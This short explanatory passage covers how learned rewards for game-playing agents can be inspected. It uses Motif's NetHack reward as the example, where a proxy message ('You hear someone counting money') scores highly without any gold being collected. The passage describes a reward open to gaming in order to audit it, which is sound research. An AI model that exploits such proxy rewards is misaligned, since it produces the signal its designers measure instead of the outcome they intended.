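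A learned reward can still be inspected when its inputs are simple, although checks for undocumented fields and invalid action numbers have no direct equivalent inside a network. Motif's reward depends only on the game's messages, so Klissarov and colleagues could list the highest-scoring ones. Most made sense, such as the one for finding a hidden door, but the list also included "It's a wall." For a version meant to encourage collecting gold, the messages that gained most included "You hear someone counting money", which signals that a vault on the level holds gold, not that the agent has collected any. A reward based on video has far too many possible inputs to list, so researchers have to test it on recordings and keep checking it as the agent's behaviour changes.
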